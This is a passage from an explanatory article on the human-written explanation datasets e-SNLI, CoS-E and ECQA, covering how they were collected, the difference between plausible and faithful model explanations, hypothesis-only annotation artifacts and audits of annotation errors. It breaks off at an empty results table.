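# Human-written explanation datasets (e-SNLI, CoS-E, ECQA) and what they show about the quality of model explanations

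## What explanation datasets are, and two meanings of a good explanation

An explanation dataset is a collection of questions and answers with a short, human-written reason for each answer. Research on how language models explain themselves often uses three of these datasets. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) provides explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (Rajani, McCann and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoS-E, short for Common Sense Explanations, which covers 8,560 multiple-choice questions in an earlier version and 10,962 in a later one. ECQA (Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) provides new explanations for 10,962 questions from the same source as CoS-E. Paid annotators wrote the explanations in all three.

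Developers train models on these human-written explanations so that the models give reasons with their answers, and then often score those reasons by comparing them with the human ones. A high score shows that a model can write what a person would have written, but not that its reasons describe what led to its answers. Most of the difficulty in using these datasets comes from confusing these two meanings of a good explanation.

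### The two tasks

e-SNLI concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence bears on another. A system receives a premise, which it takes as true, and a hypothesis, and it chooses one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. The sentence pairs come from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Samuel Bowman and colleagues released in 2015. They showed workers the caption of a photograph as the premise and asked for three new hypotheses, one to fit each label.

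In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The gold label, the answer the dataset records as correct, is contradiction. The annotator explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

CoS-E and ECQA take their questions from *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), a set of questions about everyday life meant to be easy for people but not answered outright by any passage of text. The researchers started from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday concepts and the relations between them. They showed each worker one concept, such as "river", and three others that share the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only right answer. Two more wrong options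 brought the choices to five. The researchers collected 12,247 questions and reported accuracy of 88.9% for humans and 55.9% for the best model they tried.

The first version of CoS-E used an early release of these questions, which had three options each. One question is what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The annotator explained the gold answer, "have fun", by writing that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time.

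People don't need a computer to answer questions like these, which exist to test models, as *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) points out about CommonsenseQA. Someone reading one of these explanations therefore usually knows the right answer already. This makes it fairly easy to judge whether the explanation supports the answer, but it doesn't help the reader judge whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer.

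### Forms and uses of explanation data

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 explanation datasets and found three main forms of explanation. A highlight is a set of words in the input that someone marks as the reason for the label. It should be short but sufficient, so that a reader who sees only the marked words could still arrive at the label. Some researchers also want highlights to be comprehensive, with no supporting evidence left unmarked. A free-text explanation is a justification in the writer's own words, which need not occur in the input. People write structured explanations in ordinary language but under rules, for instance as a chain of separate facts. WorldTree, a collection for school science questions, uses chains of about six facts on average.

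For inference and commonsense questions, free text has an obvious advantage over highlights. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a premise in which a race dog runs on a track and a hypothesis in which it runs around its yard. Highlighting "track" and "yard" picks out the relevant words, but the contradiction depends on the fact that people do not usually have race tracks in their yards, which neither sentence states. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, conclude that highlights necessarily fall short on such tasks because a step of the reasoning lies outside the input. Neutral pairs are even harder to highlight, because the label depends on something the premise leaves open, and no word in the text marks that. e-SNLI and CoS-E contain both highlights and free text, but the free text made them influential. The quality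 of free text is harder to control, because two good explanations of the same answer may have hardly a word in common.

The review lists three uses for such data. First, explanations can serve as an extra training signal, in the hope that a model which learns why an answer is right will answer better. Second, they can teach a model to write explanations. Some developers train a single model, called a self-rationalising model, to produce both the answer and the explanation. Others build an explain-then-predict pipeline, in which one model writes an explanation from the input and a second predicts the answer from that explanation. Third, developers can score a model's explanation against the human one, which is then called the reference explanation. Wiegreffe and Marasović say that agreement with the human text measures only the plausibility of a model's explanation.

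### Plausibility and faithfulness

The term "plausibility" comes from a debate about how to evaluate explanations of machine-learning models in general. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. For the datasets here, plausibility is how well an explanation seems to a person to support the answer.

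An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from human explanations and then comments on a model's decisions after the fact. It is trained to write convincing prose, but nothing in the training ties that prose to the decision. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the opposite example in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which mentions a model's raw weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. These are a perfectly faithful account of the model, but no human reader can use them.

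Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who consults a model that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. The judge assumes that the model's explanation is the actual basis for its prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because the explanation justifies the prediction with reasons the model didn't use.

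A related idea is persuasiveness. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguished "descriptive" explanations, which follow the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some of that accuracy to suit the reader. Herman warned that people trust models that match their expectations, so a test based on human approval can reward an explanation for agreeing with a user's mistaken picture of the model. Some authors use "persuasiveness" to mean plausibility, but it is more useful to reserve the word for how far an explanation moves a reader to accept the answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model answers the hamburger question with "indigestion" and adds that greasy food upsets the stomach. A reader may grant that this gives the answer some support and still choose "have fun". The explanation is then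 somewhat plausible but not persuasive. A similar explanation might well persuade the reader on a question whose answer they did not know.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the difference between plausibility and faithfulness that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of how good the explanation is. To judge whether an explanation matches what happened in a model, a person would have to know what happened, and then they would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations of a model's reasoning to compare others against. People can report whether an explanation convinces them, but this measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

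Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against using gold labels to judge faithfulness. Models make mistakes, and a faithful explanation of a mistake should show how the model made it. A test that expects explanations to support the correct answer therefore measures how well they match what people think the model should have done. Better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the system reached any answer.

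People generally cannot know a model's reasoning, but there are exceptions. A researcher who plants a shortcut in the training data and confirms that the model relies on it knows something about what drives the answers, and can check an explanation against that knowledge. This check relies on the planted shortcut, and the researcher's opinion of the prose adds nothing to it, so the exception does little to weaken the general claim.

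People can also predict a model's output instead of rating its explanation. Simulatability is how well an observer can do this, here with the help of the explanation. The model's actual output determines whether the prediction was right. Label leakage complicates this measure. An explanation leaks the label if an observer could guess the answer from the explanation alone. The sentence about the stick leaks, because anyone who reads that something "is not empty-handed" will suspect a contradiction without seeing the pair. Camburu and colleagues give an example that does not leak. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why a woman in the park entails a person in the park and why the same statement contradicts the claim that there is no person in the park. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, do not regard leakage as a fault in an explanation, since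 people's explanations leak more often than not, but an observer who succeeds by guessing the answer from a leak has learned little from the reasons.

### A perfect explanation that is false of the model

The e-SNLI annotators saw a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label, and wrote down why the label was right, with no model involved. The CoS-E instructions are slightly misleading on this point because they asked why "the predicted output" was the most appropriate answer, but annotators saw the gold answer.

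Let *x* be the input, *y* the gold label and *h* the human explanation. The explanation *h* depends on *x*, *y* and the annotator, but not on any model. Suppose two models reach the answer *y* in different ways but print the same explanation *e*. Any comparison of *e* with *h* gives both models the same score, even though *e* may correctly describe how one model reached its answer and not the other. Refining the comparison can't fix this, because the dataset contains no information about how either model reached its answer.

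The problem is easier to see when a model answers wrongly. Hase and colleagues consider a case where the gold label is A but the model predicts B. An explanation then scores higher on overlap with the human-written one if it argues for A, an answer the model did not give.

The datasets do not even reliably record why people choose a label. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that annotators often explain labels that somebody else assigned, on the assumption that the annotators agree with those labels. An annotator who doubts the label may be offering a hypothesis or a guess.

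The pair with the stick shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose one part of a system chooses the label from the hypothesis alone. It has learned from its training data that hypotheses describing an absence tend to be contradictions, so it answers "contradiction" when it sees "empty-handed". Another part, which reads both sentences, then outputs the human explanation word for word. The label is correct, and anyone who finds the annotator's explanation convincing must find the system's equally convincing. Yet the explanation attributes the label to the stick, which had no influence on it. If the premise were changed to "An adult dressed in black has nothing in either hand", a reader who trusted the explanation would expect a different label, but the system would still answer "contradiction".

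A model can often label SNLI pairs correctly without performing inference. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on SNLI hypotheses without their premises. The classifier treats a sentence as a collection of words and two-word sequences, yet it predicted the gold label for 67.0% of the test pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct for 34.3%.

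The explanation is that the workers, who had to write three hypotheses at a time, fell back on habits that left patterns in their wording. Gururangan and colleagues measured these patterns with pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were independent. "Nobody" and "no" signal contradiction, as do "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" signal entailment. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer, often because the worker added a purpose or a cause. Some of these habits may come from the example in the workers' instructions, where two dogs in a field became "animals outdoors".

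Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether full models, which receive both sentences, exploit such cues. They divided the SNLI test pairs into those their premise-blind classifier got right (easy) and those it got wrong (hard), and ran three leading models of the day on each group. The models scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on the easy pairs and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the hard ones. Scores around 70% are far above chance, so the models were using the premise at least some of the time, but the gap of more than 20 points suggests that they also relied heavily on the hypothesis.

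Later work has found the same cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier built on the language model BERT, using only the hypotheses, reached 72% on SNLI and 88% on inference pairs written by GPT-4. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that a hypothesis-only model is most confident about contradictions, and that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are among its strongest features. Hypothesis-only models did well on SNLI but poorly on the harder pairs introduced in *Adversarial NLI* (2019), so the weakness is in the data rather than in inference itself.

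Camburu and colleagues knew of the 67% result and thought explanations might be a remedy. They trained one model to write explanations from the hypothesis alone and another to predict labels from it, then checked the first 100 test pairs by hand. The label model got 66 right. The explanation model scored only 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete explanations. They concluded that producing a correct explanation from spurious cues is about ten times as hard as producing a correct label.

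That finding does show something about what it takes to write a good explanation, since a system that produces one for the stick pair has almost certainly processed the premise somewhere. But the premise may not have influenced the label, and in the imagined system it did not. A single model could also behave this way. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith note that a large model which learns both to label and to imitate human explanations could become good at each without relying on shared information in its parameters. They quote a warning from Narang and colleagues, who built a widely used self-rationalising model, that it "could potentially just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

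Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4, which is far more capable than the models of 2018. When asked whether it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that most people in Morocco do not eat pork for religious reasons. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. Such a mismatch does not prove that the explanation was wrong about the model, because people fill in missing steps with their own knowledge, which may differ from the model's. Still, across the explanations that Chen and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, how plausible people found an explanation did not correlate with how well it let them infer the model's answers to related questions.

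## How the explanations were collected

The annotators for e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA were all asked to justify an answer that someone else had already chosen. The three research teams differed in how much they told annotators about what to include and in how strictly they checked the results. These choices shaped much of what the annotators wrote. e-SNLI explanations usually make sense without the sentence pair, many CoS-E explanations are a single short clause, and ECQA explanations argue against the wrong answers as well as for the right one.

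### e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a sentence pair with its gold label and had to explain the label.

The labels came before the explanations, and in a sense before the hypotheses, since SNLI's workers wrote each hypothesis to fit a label. The literal reason the pair about the stick counts as a contradiction is that a worker was asked to write one. The e-SNLI annotator had no access to that worker's thinking, but could use the two sentences to build an argument that would lead a reader to the label.

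For e-SNLI, workers first highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote an explanation using those words. The highlighting rules depended on the label. For an entailment pair, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise. For a contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence. For a neutral pair, they had to highlight at least one word in the hypothesis and could not highlight any in the premise.

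Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gives the reason for the neutral rule. Workers tended to look for details in the premise that the hypothesis left out, but a neutral label depends on what the hypothesis adds. For example, one premise describes a laughing child in a yellow plastic safety swing, with a dark-haired woman in pink and coral pants standing behind her. The hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." It doesn't mention the colour of the swing or the woman's clothes, but those omissions don't affect the label. The pair is neutral because the premise doesn't establish that the woman and child are related. Camburu restricted the highlights to the hypothesis, which steered workers towards words like "mother" and "daughter". The explanation in the dataset is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

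The other two labels caused less confusion. A contradiction usually works in both directions. Holding a stick, for example, rules out being empty-handed, and vice versa. For entailment, people naturally write that a dog is an animal, not that an animal is a dog.

The neutral rule helped workers write better sentences, but the highlights it produced have little value as explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe these highlights as an intermediate step towards the free text, and they recommend against using human highlights that do not indicate the label to evaluate a model's highlights.

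Checks in the browser blocked explanations that broke certain rules. An explanation needed at least three tokens, which are roughly words, and could not be a copy of the premise or the hypothesis. It had to contain at least half of the highlighted words with their original spelling. Camburu and colleagues did not require all of them, because workers might have written ungrammatical sentences to fit them in. The explanation also had to contain some words that the worker had not highlighted, since a good explanation needs to state the link between the key words.

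All of these checks concern the form of an explanation. Suppose a worker on the stick pair highlighted "stick" and "empty-handed" and then typed "A stick is always empty-handed." This nonsensical explanation would have passed because it is long enough, reuses the highlighted words, adds others and copies neither sentence in the pair.

Camburu and colleagues relied on instructions to guide the content of the explanations, asking workers to focus on the non-obvious elements and skip whatever the two sentences had in common. For entailment, workers had to justify every part of the hypothesis that did not appear in the premise. For neutral and contradictory pairs, one good reason was enough, although the instructions encouraged workers to give them all. The requirements differed because one unsupported detail makes a hypothesis neutral and one clash makes it a contradiction, but entailment requires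 support for everything in the hypothesis. Entailment explanations were therefore the easiest to leave incomplete, and the researchers' own quality check found the most errors in them.

Workers also had to write explanations that a reader could understand without seeing the sentence pair. Camburu and colleagues preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women", because the second doesn't tell a reader who "they" are or what they were doing. This requirement makes the explanations pleasant to read in isolation, but it also makes label leakage more likely. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that a free-text explanation can be valid without being self-contained. They worry that later researchers will mistake one dataset's rule for a general standard, and they suggest that dataset creators document which of their rules an explanation must satisfy to be valid.

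After collection, Camburu and colleagues searched for explanations that workers had written from templates. Common ones were "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]" for neutral pairs and "[entire premise] implies [entire hypothesis]" for entailment. These are true of any correctly labelled pair, so a program could generate them without understanding either sentence. The researchers compiled a list of templates, 56 by Wiegreffe and Marasović's count, and filled in each one with the sentences of the pair. If fewer than 10 single-character changes (the edit distance) would turn the result into the worker's explanation, they discarded the explanation and collected a new one. They replaced 11% of the dataset this way.

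The filter was designed to catch only explanations that were little more than the whole premise and hypothesis joined by a stock phrase, so a worker could escape it by adding another clause. *NILE* (2020), a paper on an inference system trained with e-SNLI, applied a broader rule and dropped every training example whose explanation contained the full text of either sentence. This left about 532,000 training examples. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "esnli"* lists 549,367, so roughly 3% of the training explanations still contained an entire premise or hypothesis.

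According to the same card, the validation set has 9,842 pairs and the test set 9,824. Researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of a model and the test set for the final score. Camburu and colleagues collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair, or about 608,000 in total. Researchers can use the extra explanations to measure how closely different people's explanations match, as a baseline for how closely a model's should match any one person's.

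In the published e-SNLI paper, Camburu and colleagues report 6,325 workers, who wrote an average of 86 explanations each. An earlier version gives the average as 860, and Wiegreffe and Marasović repeat that figure when they warn that a small pool of annotators can dominate a dataset. The lower number must be right, because 6,325 workers writing 860 explanations each would have produced over five million, far more than e-SNLI contains. The warning still applies, because both versions report a standard deviation of 403, nearly five times the correct average, so a minority of workers must have written far more than the rest. Given that average and standard deviation, an explanation picked at random comes from a worker who wrote, on average, nearly 2,000. A model trained on e-SNLI may therefore learn the writing habits of a few prolific workers as well as whatever it learns about inference.

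In her thesis, Camburu uses "correct explanation" to mean a correct argument for the gold label, and warns against confusing this with a faithful explanation. Every rule in the protocol, from the highlighting to the template filter, was meant to make explanations correct in this sense.

### CoS-E

Rajani and colleagues also used Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a question, its answer choices and the correct answer, with the prompt "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Here too, the worker first highlighted words in the question that justified the answer, then wrote a brief explanation based on them. The instructions described the explanation as something that could serve as the commonsense reasoning behind the question.

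The browser checks were lighter than those for e-SNLI. Workers had to highlight at least one word and write an explanation of at least four words, and they could not simply copy a piece of the question or of an answer choice. They did not have to reuse the highlighted words or make the explanation self-contained. Rajani and colleagues later removed formulaic explanations, such as those stating that the answer "is the only option that is correct", and had workers write new ones.

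One question describes people preparing for a long hike and asks what one of them put the food in. The choices are "recycling center", "house" and "backpack". The annotator wrote, "Backpacks are used on hikes." This is only one word over the minimum, but it is a reasonable explanation because it supplies the real-world fact that connects the question to the answer. Readers still have to infer that a recycling center would not be useful on a hike.

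Only one worker explained each question in CoS-E, so the dataset doesn't show how much people's explanations of the same question vary. A low score for a model could therefore mean either that its explanation is poor or that it is good but different from the worker's. If the worker wrote something strange, that text is still the only reference explanation for the question. Some workers pasted the same sentence into many different questions, which the browser checks could not catch because they examined one submission at a time.

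The instructions did not tell workers to discuss the wrong answers, but Rajani and colleagues noticed that many explanations mentioned one. They found that these workers were explaining by elimination, which they took as a sign that many of the questions are hard to reason about even for people. Another possible reason is the phrase "most appropriate" in the prompt. Several choices for a CommonsenseQA question may be acceptable to some degree, and the natural way to defend the best one is to say what is wrong with the others.

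CoS-E has two versions because CommonsenseQA has two. CommonsenseQA v1.0 has three answer choices per question. Shortly before Rajani and colleagues submitted the final version of their paper, the CommonsenseQA organisers released v1.11, which is harder and has five choices, and the team published explanations for it too. CoS-E v1.0 has 7,610 explanations for training questions and 950 for development (validation) questions. CoS-E v1.11 has 9,741 and 1,221. Neither version includes explanations for the test questions.

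Results on CoS-E v1.0 and v1.11 are not comparable. Random guessing gets a third of the answers right on v1.0 and a fifth on v1.11. A worker who explains by elimination has to rule out two choices in v1.0 and four in v1.11. Rajani and colleagues' system, which generates an explanation before answering, scored 64.7% on the v1.0 test questions and 55.7% on those of v1.11. Results reported on "CoS-E" without a version number are therefore hard to interpret.

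The light protocol makes more sense given that the researchers collected CoS-E mainly as training material, to help a language model produce reasoning that would improve its answers. They acknowledged that many explanations remained noisy after the checks, but judged them good enough for that purpose. Training can work despite a fair amount of noise because the model learns from thousands of examples. But each reference explanation has to be good, because the score for its question depends on that one text.

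### ECQA

Two years later, Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues, in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, returned to the same questions with a more demanding idea of an explanation. They argued that two things were holding the field back: nobody had set out what an explanation of a commonsense answer should contain, and there was no high-quality dataset of such explanations. They did not think that a single definition was possible, but they proposed four desiderata:

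- **Comprehensive:** the explanation includes all the information and reasoning needed to explain the answer, including commonsense facts that the question does not mention.
- **Refutation complete:** it explains why the correct choice is right and also why each of the others is wrong or less suitable.
- **Minimal:** it contains nothing irrelevant or redundant, and in particular does not repeat what is already in the question.
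- **Coherent:** the facts form a connected, natural piece of prose.

It is hard to tell whether a paragraph meets these requirements, particularly since the first two favour longer explanations and the third favours shorter ones. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore had annotators break each explanation into parts before writing it as prose. For a question *q* with correct answer *a* and a list *I* of incorrect choices, the annotator writes a set *S* of properties, which are simple statements of commonsense fact. Each property should be atomic, meaning that it cannot be split into two independent facts. *S* consists of positive properties, *S*⁺, which justify *a*, and negative properties, *S*⁻, which refute the choices in *I*. It is minimal if removing any property would leave *a* without a full justification or at least one choice in *I* without a refutation.

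The desiderata are easier to apply to a list of properties than to a paragraph. An annotator or checker can see whether each choice has a property, then whether each property is necessary.

Aggarwal and colleagues hired a private firm instead of using a public crowdsourcing site. For each question, an annotator at the firm saw the five choices, the correct answer and the target concept, a label that CommonsenseQA attaches to the question. The annotator wrote the positive properties, the negative properties and finally a free-flow explanation, a paragraph combining them. Annotators were told to write at least one property per answer choice and to break up complex sentences. The paragraph was supposed to include everything in the properties without adding material from the question or the choices.

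The firm gave all questions with the same target concept to the same annotator. This sped up the work and made explanations on the same subject less likely to contradict each other, but it also meant that one person's understanding of a concept shaped every explanation involving it. A separate team at the firm checked quality, and the researchers made random checks of their own. Annotators could mark a question as ambiguous instead of defending its answer. They marked only 32, which the researchers left out of their experiments.

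ECQA covers the same training and development questions as CoS-E v1.11. On average, an annotator wrote 2.05 positive and 4.26 negative properties per question, each about ten words long. Each question has four wrong choices, so most wrong choices received a single refutation. ECQA's free-flow explanations average 49.52 words, compared with 6.82 for CoS-E.

Part of that extra length is new information. Aggarwal and colleagues counted the distinct nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each annotation that did not appear in the question or its choices. Their averages add up to about 13.6 such words for ECQA and 2.7 for CoS-E.

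### The frisbee question

The difference between the two protocols is clearest in their explanations of the same answer. Aggarwal and colleagues give the question "Where is a frisbee in play likely to be?", with the choices "outside", "park", "roof", "tree" and "air". The correct answer is "air".

The CoS-E explanation is "A frisbee floats on air."

The ECQA annotator wrote one positive property, which describes a frisbee as a concave plastic disc designed for skimming through the air in an outdoor game. The four negative properties are that a frisbee can be outside or in a park at any time, even when nobody is playing with it, and on a roof or in a tree after play. The free-flow paragraph combines these properties in 48 words. It begins with the description of the disc, concludes that "while in play it is most likely to be in the air", and then covers the other choices.

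The CoS-E sentence supports the answer, but it would hardly persuade someone who had chosen "park". That person could accept that a frisbee floats on air and still point out that people play with frisbees in parks. The ECQA paragraph at least addresses this objection. A frisbee might be in a park whether or not anyone is playing, so a park has no special connection with a frisbee being in play.

The response is not conclusive, however. The question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be, and a frisbee in play is very likely to be outside and may well be in a park. That it can also be in those places at other times does not make either answer wrong. The annotator found a way to read the question so that "air" is the best answer, and knowing in advance that "air" was correct helped. If the dataset had listed "outside" as the answer, an annotator could have explained it just as fluently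 by saying that people play frisbee outdoors because they need the space.

The protocol also works poorly for choices that need no serious refutation. For a question about what people do early in the day, the correct answer is "eat eggs" and one wrong choice is "skydive". The annotator's negative property for "skydive" is that it is an irrelevant answer, which is a judgment rather than a fact about the world. For another wrong choice, "believe in god", the annotator wrote a sensible property, that belief is not restricted to a part of the day, but left it out of the free-flow paragraph. The paragraph is therefore not refutation complete, even though the list of properties is.

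Despite these lapses, three judges strongly preferred ECQA's explanations to CoS-E's. Aggarwal and colleagues showed them both explanations, unlabelled, for 100 questions, and the judges rated ECQA better overall in 92.33% of cases and CoS-E better in 0.33%. The judges also compared the explanations on comprehensiveness, refutation completeness and minimality. ECQA's annotators had written with those goals in mind and CoS-E's had not, so the result is better evidence of whether ECQA's annotators followed their instructions than of which explanations would be more useful to a reader.

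Aggarwal and colleagues set out to explain the gold answer "in a model oblivious fashion", without regard to how a model works. They contrast this with explaining the answer that a model predicted, which they think makes more sense for some kinds of question answering. For example, a system that answers questions from a database may translate the question into a formal query and run it. Because running the query produces the answer, the query both explains the answer and records how the system reached it. A commonsense answer comes with no such query, and the ECQA explanations aim instead to capture how a person would justify an answer when presented with it.

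### The protocols compared

| | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Items explained** | About 569,000 sentence pairs | 8,560 questions (v1.0, three choices) or 10,962 (v1.11, five choices) | 10,962 questions, five choices each |
| **What the annotator saw** | Premise, hypothesis and gold label | Question, answer choices and gold answer | Question, target concept, answer choices and gold answer |
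| **Constraints on the text** | Highlight words under label-specific rules, reuse at least half of them, add others; self-contained | Highlight words in the question, then write a brief explanation based on them | Positive and negative properties, at least one per choice, then a paragraph combining them |
| **Checks** | Browser checks on length, copying and use of highlights; template filter, with 11% re-annotated | Browser checks on length, copying and presence of a highlight; removal of formulaic answers | Separate quality team at the firm; random checks by the researchers |
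| **Explanations per item** | One for training pairs, three for validation and test pairs | One | One paragraph, plus about six properties |
| **Length** | Minimum of three tokens; Camburu and colleagues cut texts at 40 tokens for their models | Minimum of four words; average of 6.82 | Average of 49.52 words for the paragraph |
| **What the text can be evidence of** | How a worker argues for a given label and, on test pairs, how far such arguments vary | A short reason that one worker found for a given answer | The case that an annotator can make for a given answer and against the alternatives |

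The last row matters most when a model gets an answer wrong. Suppose a model answers the frisbee question with "tree". The reference explanation in CoS-E doesn't mention trees, so comparing the two explanations shows only that the model argued for a different answer. ECQA does cover wrong answers, but only with reasons against them. A researcher could use its reason against "tree" to judge whether the model's defence of its answer is sound. But if the model chose "tree" because the words "frisbee" and "tree" often occur together in its training data, and reported this accurately, its explanation would match neither dataset.

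CoS-E v1.11 and ECQA cover the same questions, so researchers can vary the style of explanation while keeping the questions fixed, but they need to account for the datasets' different splits. For their experiments, Aggarwal and colleagues pooled the questions and split them at random into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. About 89% of the pooled questions come from CoS-E's training set, so roughly nine in ten of ECQA's test questions should also be in it. A model trained on CoS-E and tested on ECQA's test questions would already have seen most of them and their answers.

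### Related datasets

*e-SNLI-VE* replaces SNLI's premises, which are photo captions, with the photographs themselves and keeps the hypotheses, labels and explanations. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had never seen the photographs, and Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the replacement introduced a significant number of errors. Neutral pairs are especially prone to these errors. Camburu's thesis gives the premise "Two doctors perform surgery on patient" and the hypothesis that the patient is a man. The pair is neutral because the caption does not mention the patient's sex. If the photograph shows a man, the correct label becomes entailment, and an explanation that correctly argued for "neutral" based on the caption is now wrong.

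*e-SNLI-VE* (2020) describes a partial correction, in which 2,060 hired workers provided new labels and explanations. The final dataset has 5,659 new explanations in the validation set and 5,676 in the test set. All 529,527 training explanations come directly from e-SNLI, and the neutral training pairs remain uncorrected. A model trained on these pairs can therefore learn to produce fluent arguments for labels that the image contradicts.

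Other projects changed who writes the explanation or what form it takes. In Sen-Making, the forerunner of ComVE, the task is to choose which of two statements makes more sense and explain why. Its annotators were students and the researchers themselves, according to Wiegreffe and Marasović's review. This allows closer supervision than a crowdsourcing site but limits the size, here to 2,021 examples. StrategyQA contains questions whose wording does not reveal the reasoning steps needed to answer them. Its annotators wrote those steps out separately, with highlights, and each of the 2,780 questions has three such explanations. Readers can check the steps one at a time, as they can with ECQA's properties. They can also compare the three explanations to see whether people break a problem down in the same way, which is not possible with ECQA.

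The annotators of e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA were given the answers they explained. Wiegreffe and Marasović think it is better to collect the answer and the explanation from the same person, or at least to ask annotators whether they agree with the answer before they explain it. They cite Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a dataset of questions about images, as a model of careful collection. Its annotators had to pass a qualifying exam. They wrote their own questions about an image, answered them, and gave a reason of at least five words for each answer, so they were explaining answers they believed. The lead researcher reviewed their work every 48 hours.

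## Audits of the human explanations: errors, templates and disagreement

Researchers who score a model against a human explanation assume that the human explanation is good. Several teams have tested this assumption by reading samples of e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA, and their estimates of the share of inadequate explanations range from under 10% to nearly 90%. The estimates vary because the datasets differ greatly in quality and because the teams applied different standards. Some checked whether an explanation was correct, some whether it was a valid argument, and some whether it added anything to the question and answer.

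### Errors in e-SNLI

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations from 0 (incorrect) to 1 (correct). For neutral and contradictory pairs, one correct argument was enough for full marks. For entailment pairs, an explanation that gave only *k* of the *n* arguments needed scored *k*/*n*. In one entailment pair, the premise describes three young men in hoods who stand in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture. The researchers thought this entailment needed three arguments. When they later graded their models by the same scheme, an explanation that gave only one of these, that three young men are people, scored 0.33.

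The error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 7.26% for neutral and 9.38% for contradiction. These are percentages of marks lost. An explanation that gives two arguments out of three counts as only a third of an error, so more than 9.62% of the explanations must have been faulty.

The overall error rate of 9.62% also seems inconsistent with the rates for the three labels. SNLI has nearly equal numbers of each label, so the overall rate should be close to the plain average of the three, which is about 12%. For it to be as low as 9.62%, entailment pairs could make up at most 19% of the sample, and a random sample of 1,000 would almost never contain so few. Camburu and colleagues do not say how many pairs of each label they graded, so the cause is unclear. For a balanced set of pairs, 12% is the safer estimate.

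Entailment explanations did worst partly because workers had an incentive to write short texts and often stopped after one argument. In many entailment pairs, the hypothesis also repeats part of the premise, and workers just paraphrased one of the sentences. Camburu concedes in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that this is not strictly an error, because such pairs contain nothing that needs explaining. She still counted the paraphrases as errors because a worker could have phrased the point as an argument.

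The low rate for neutral pairs may be partly due to a lenient standard. In one pair, the premise describes three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis describes them putting out a fire inside it. A model's explanation for the neutral label was that they "may not be putting out a fire inside of the subway station". Camburu and colleagues gave this full marks, even though it states only that the hypothesis might be false, which is part of what "neutral" means.

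A correct model explanation can lose marks if the reference explanation is wrong or incomplete. For example, if the reference for the pair about the picture gives only one of the three arguments, a model that gives all three will have much of its text unmatched, and it may score below a model that gives only that one argument.

### Are the explanations valid arguments?

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, applied a more formal standard to explanations from e-SNLI and two datasets of science questions, WorldTree and QASC. From e-SNLI they took only entailment pairs and checked whether the premise and explanation together entail the hypothesis. Two researchers in language processing translated the sentences into formal logic, which exposes gaps that readers would fill without noticing, and then sorted each explanation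 into one of five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Share of the e-SNLI sample |
|---|---|---|
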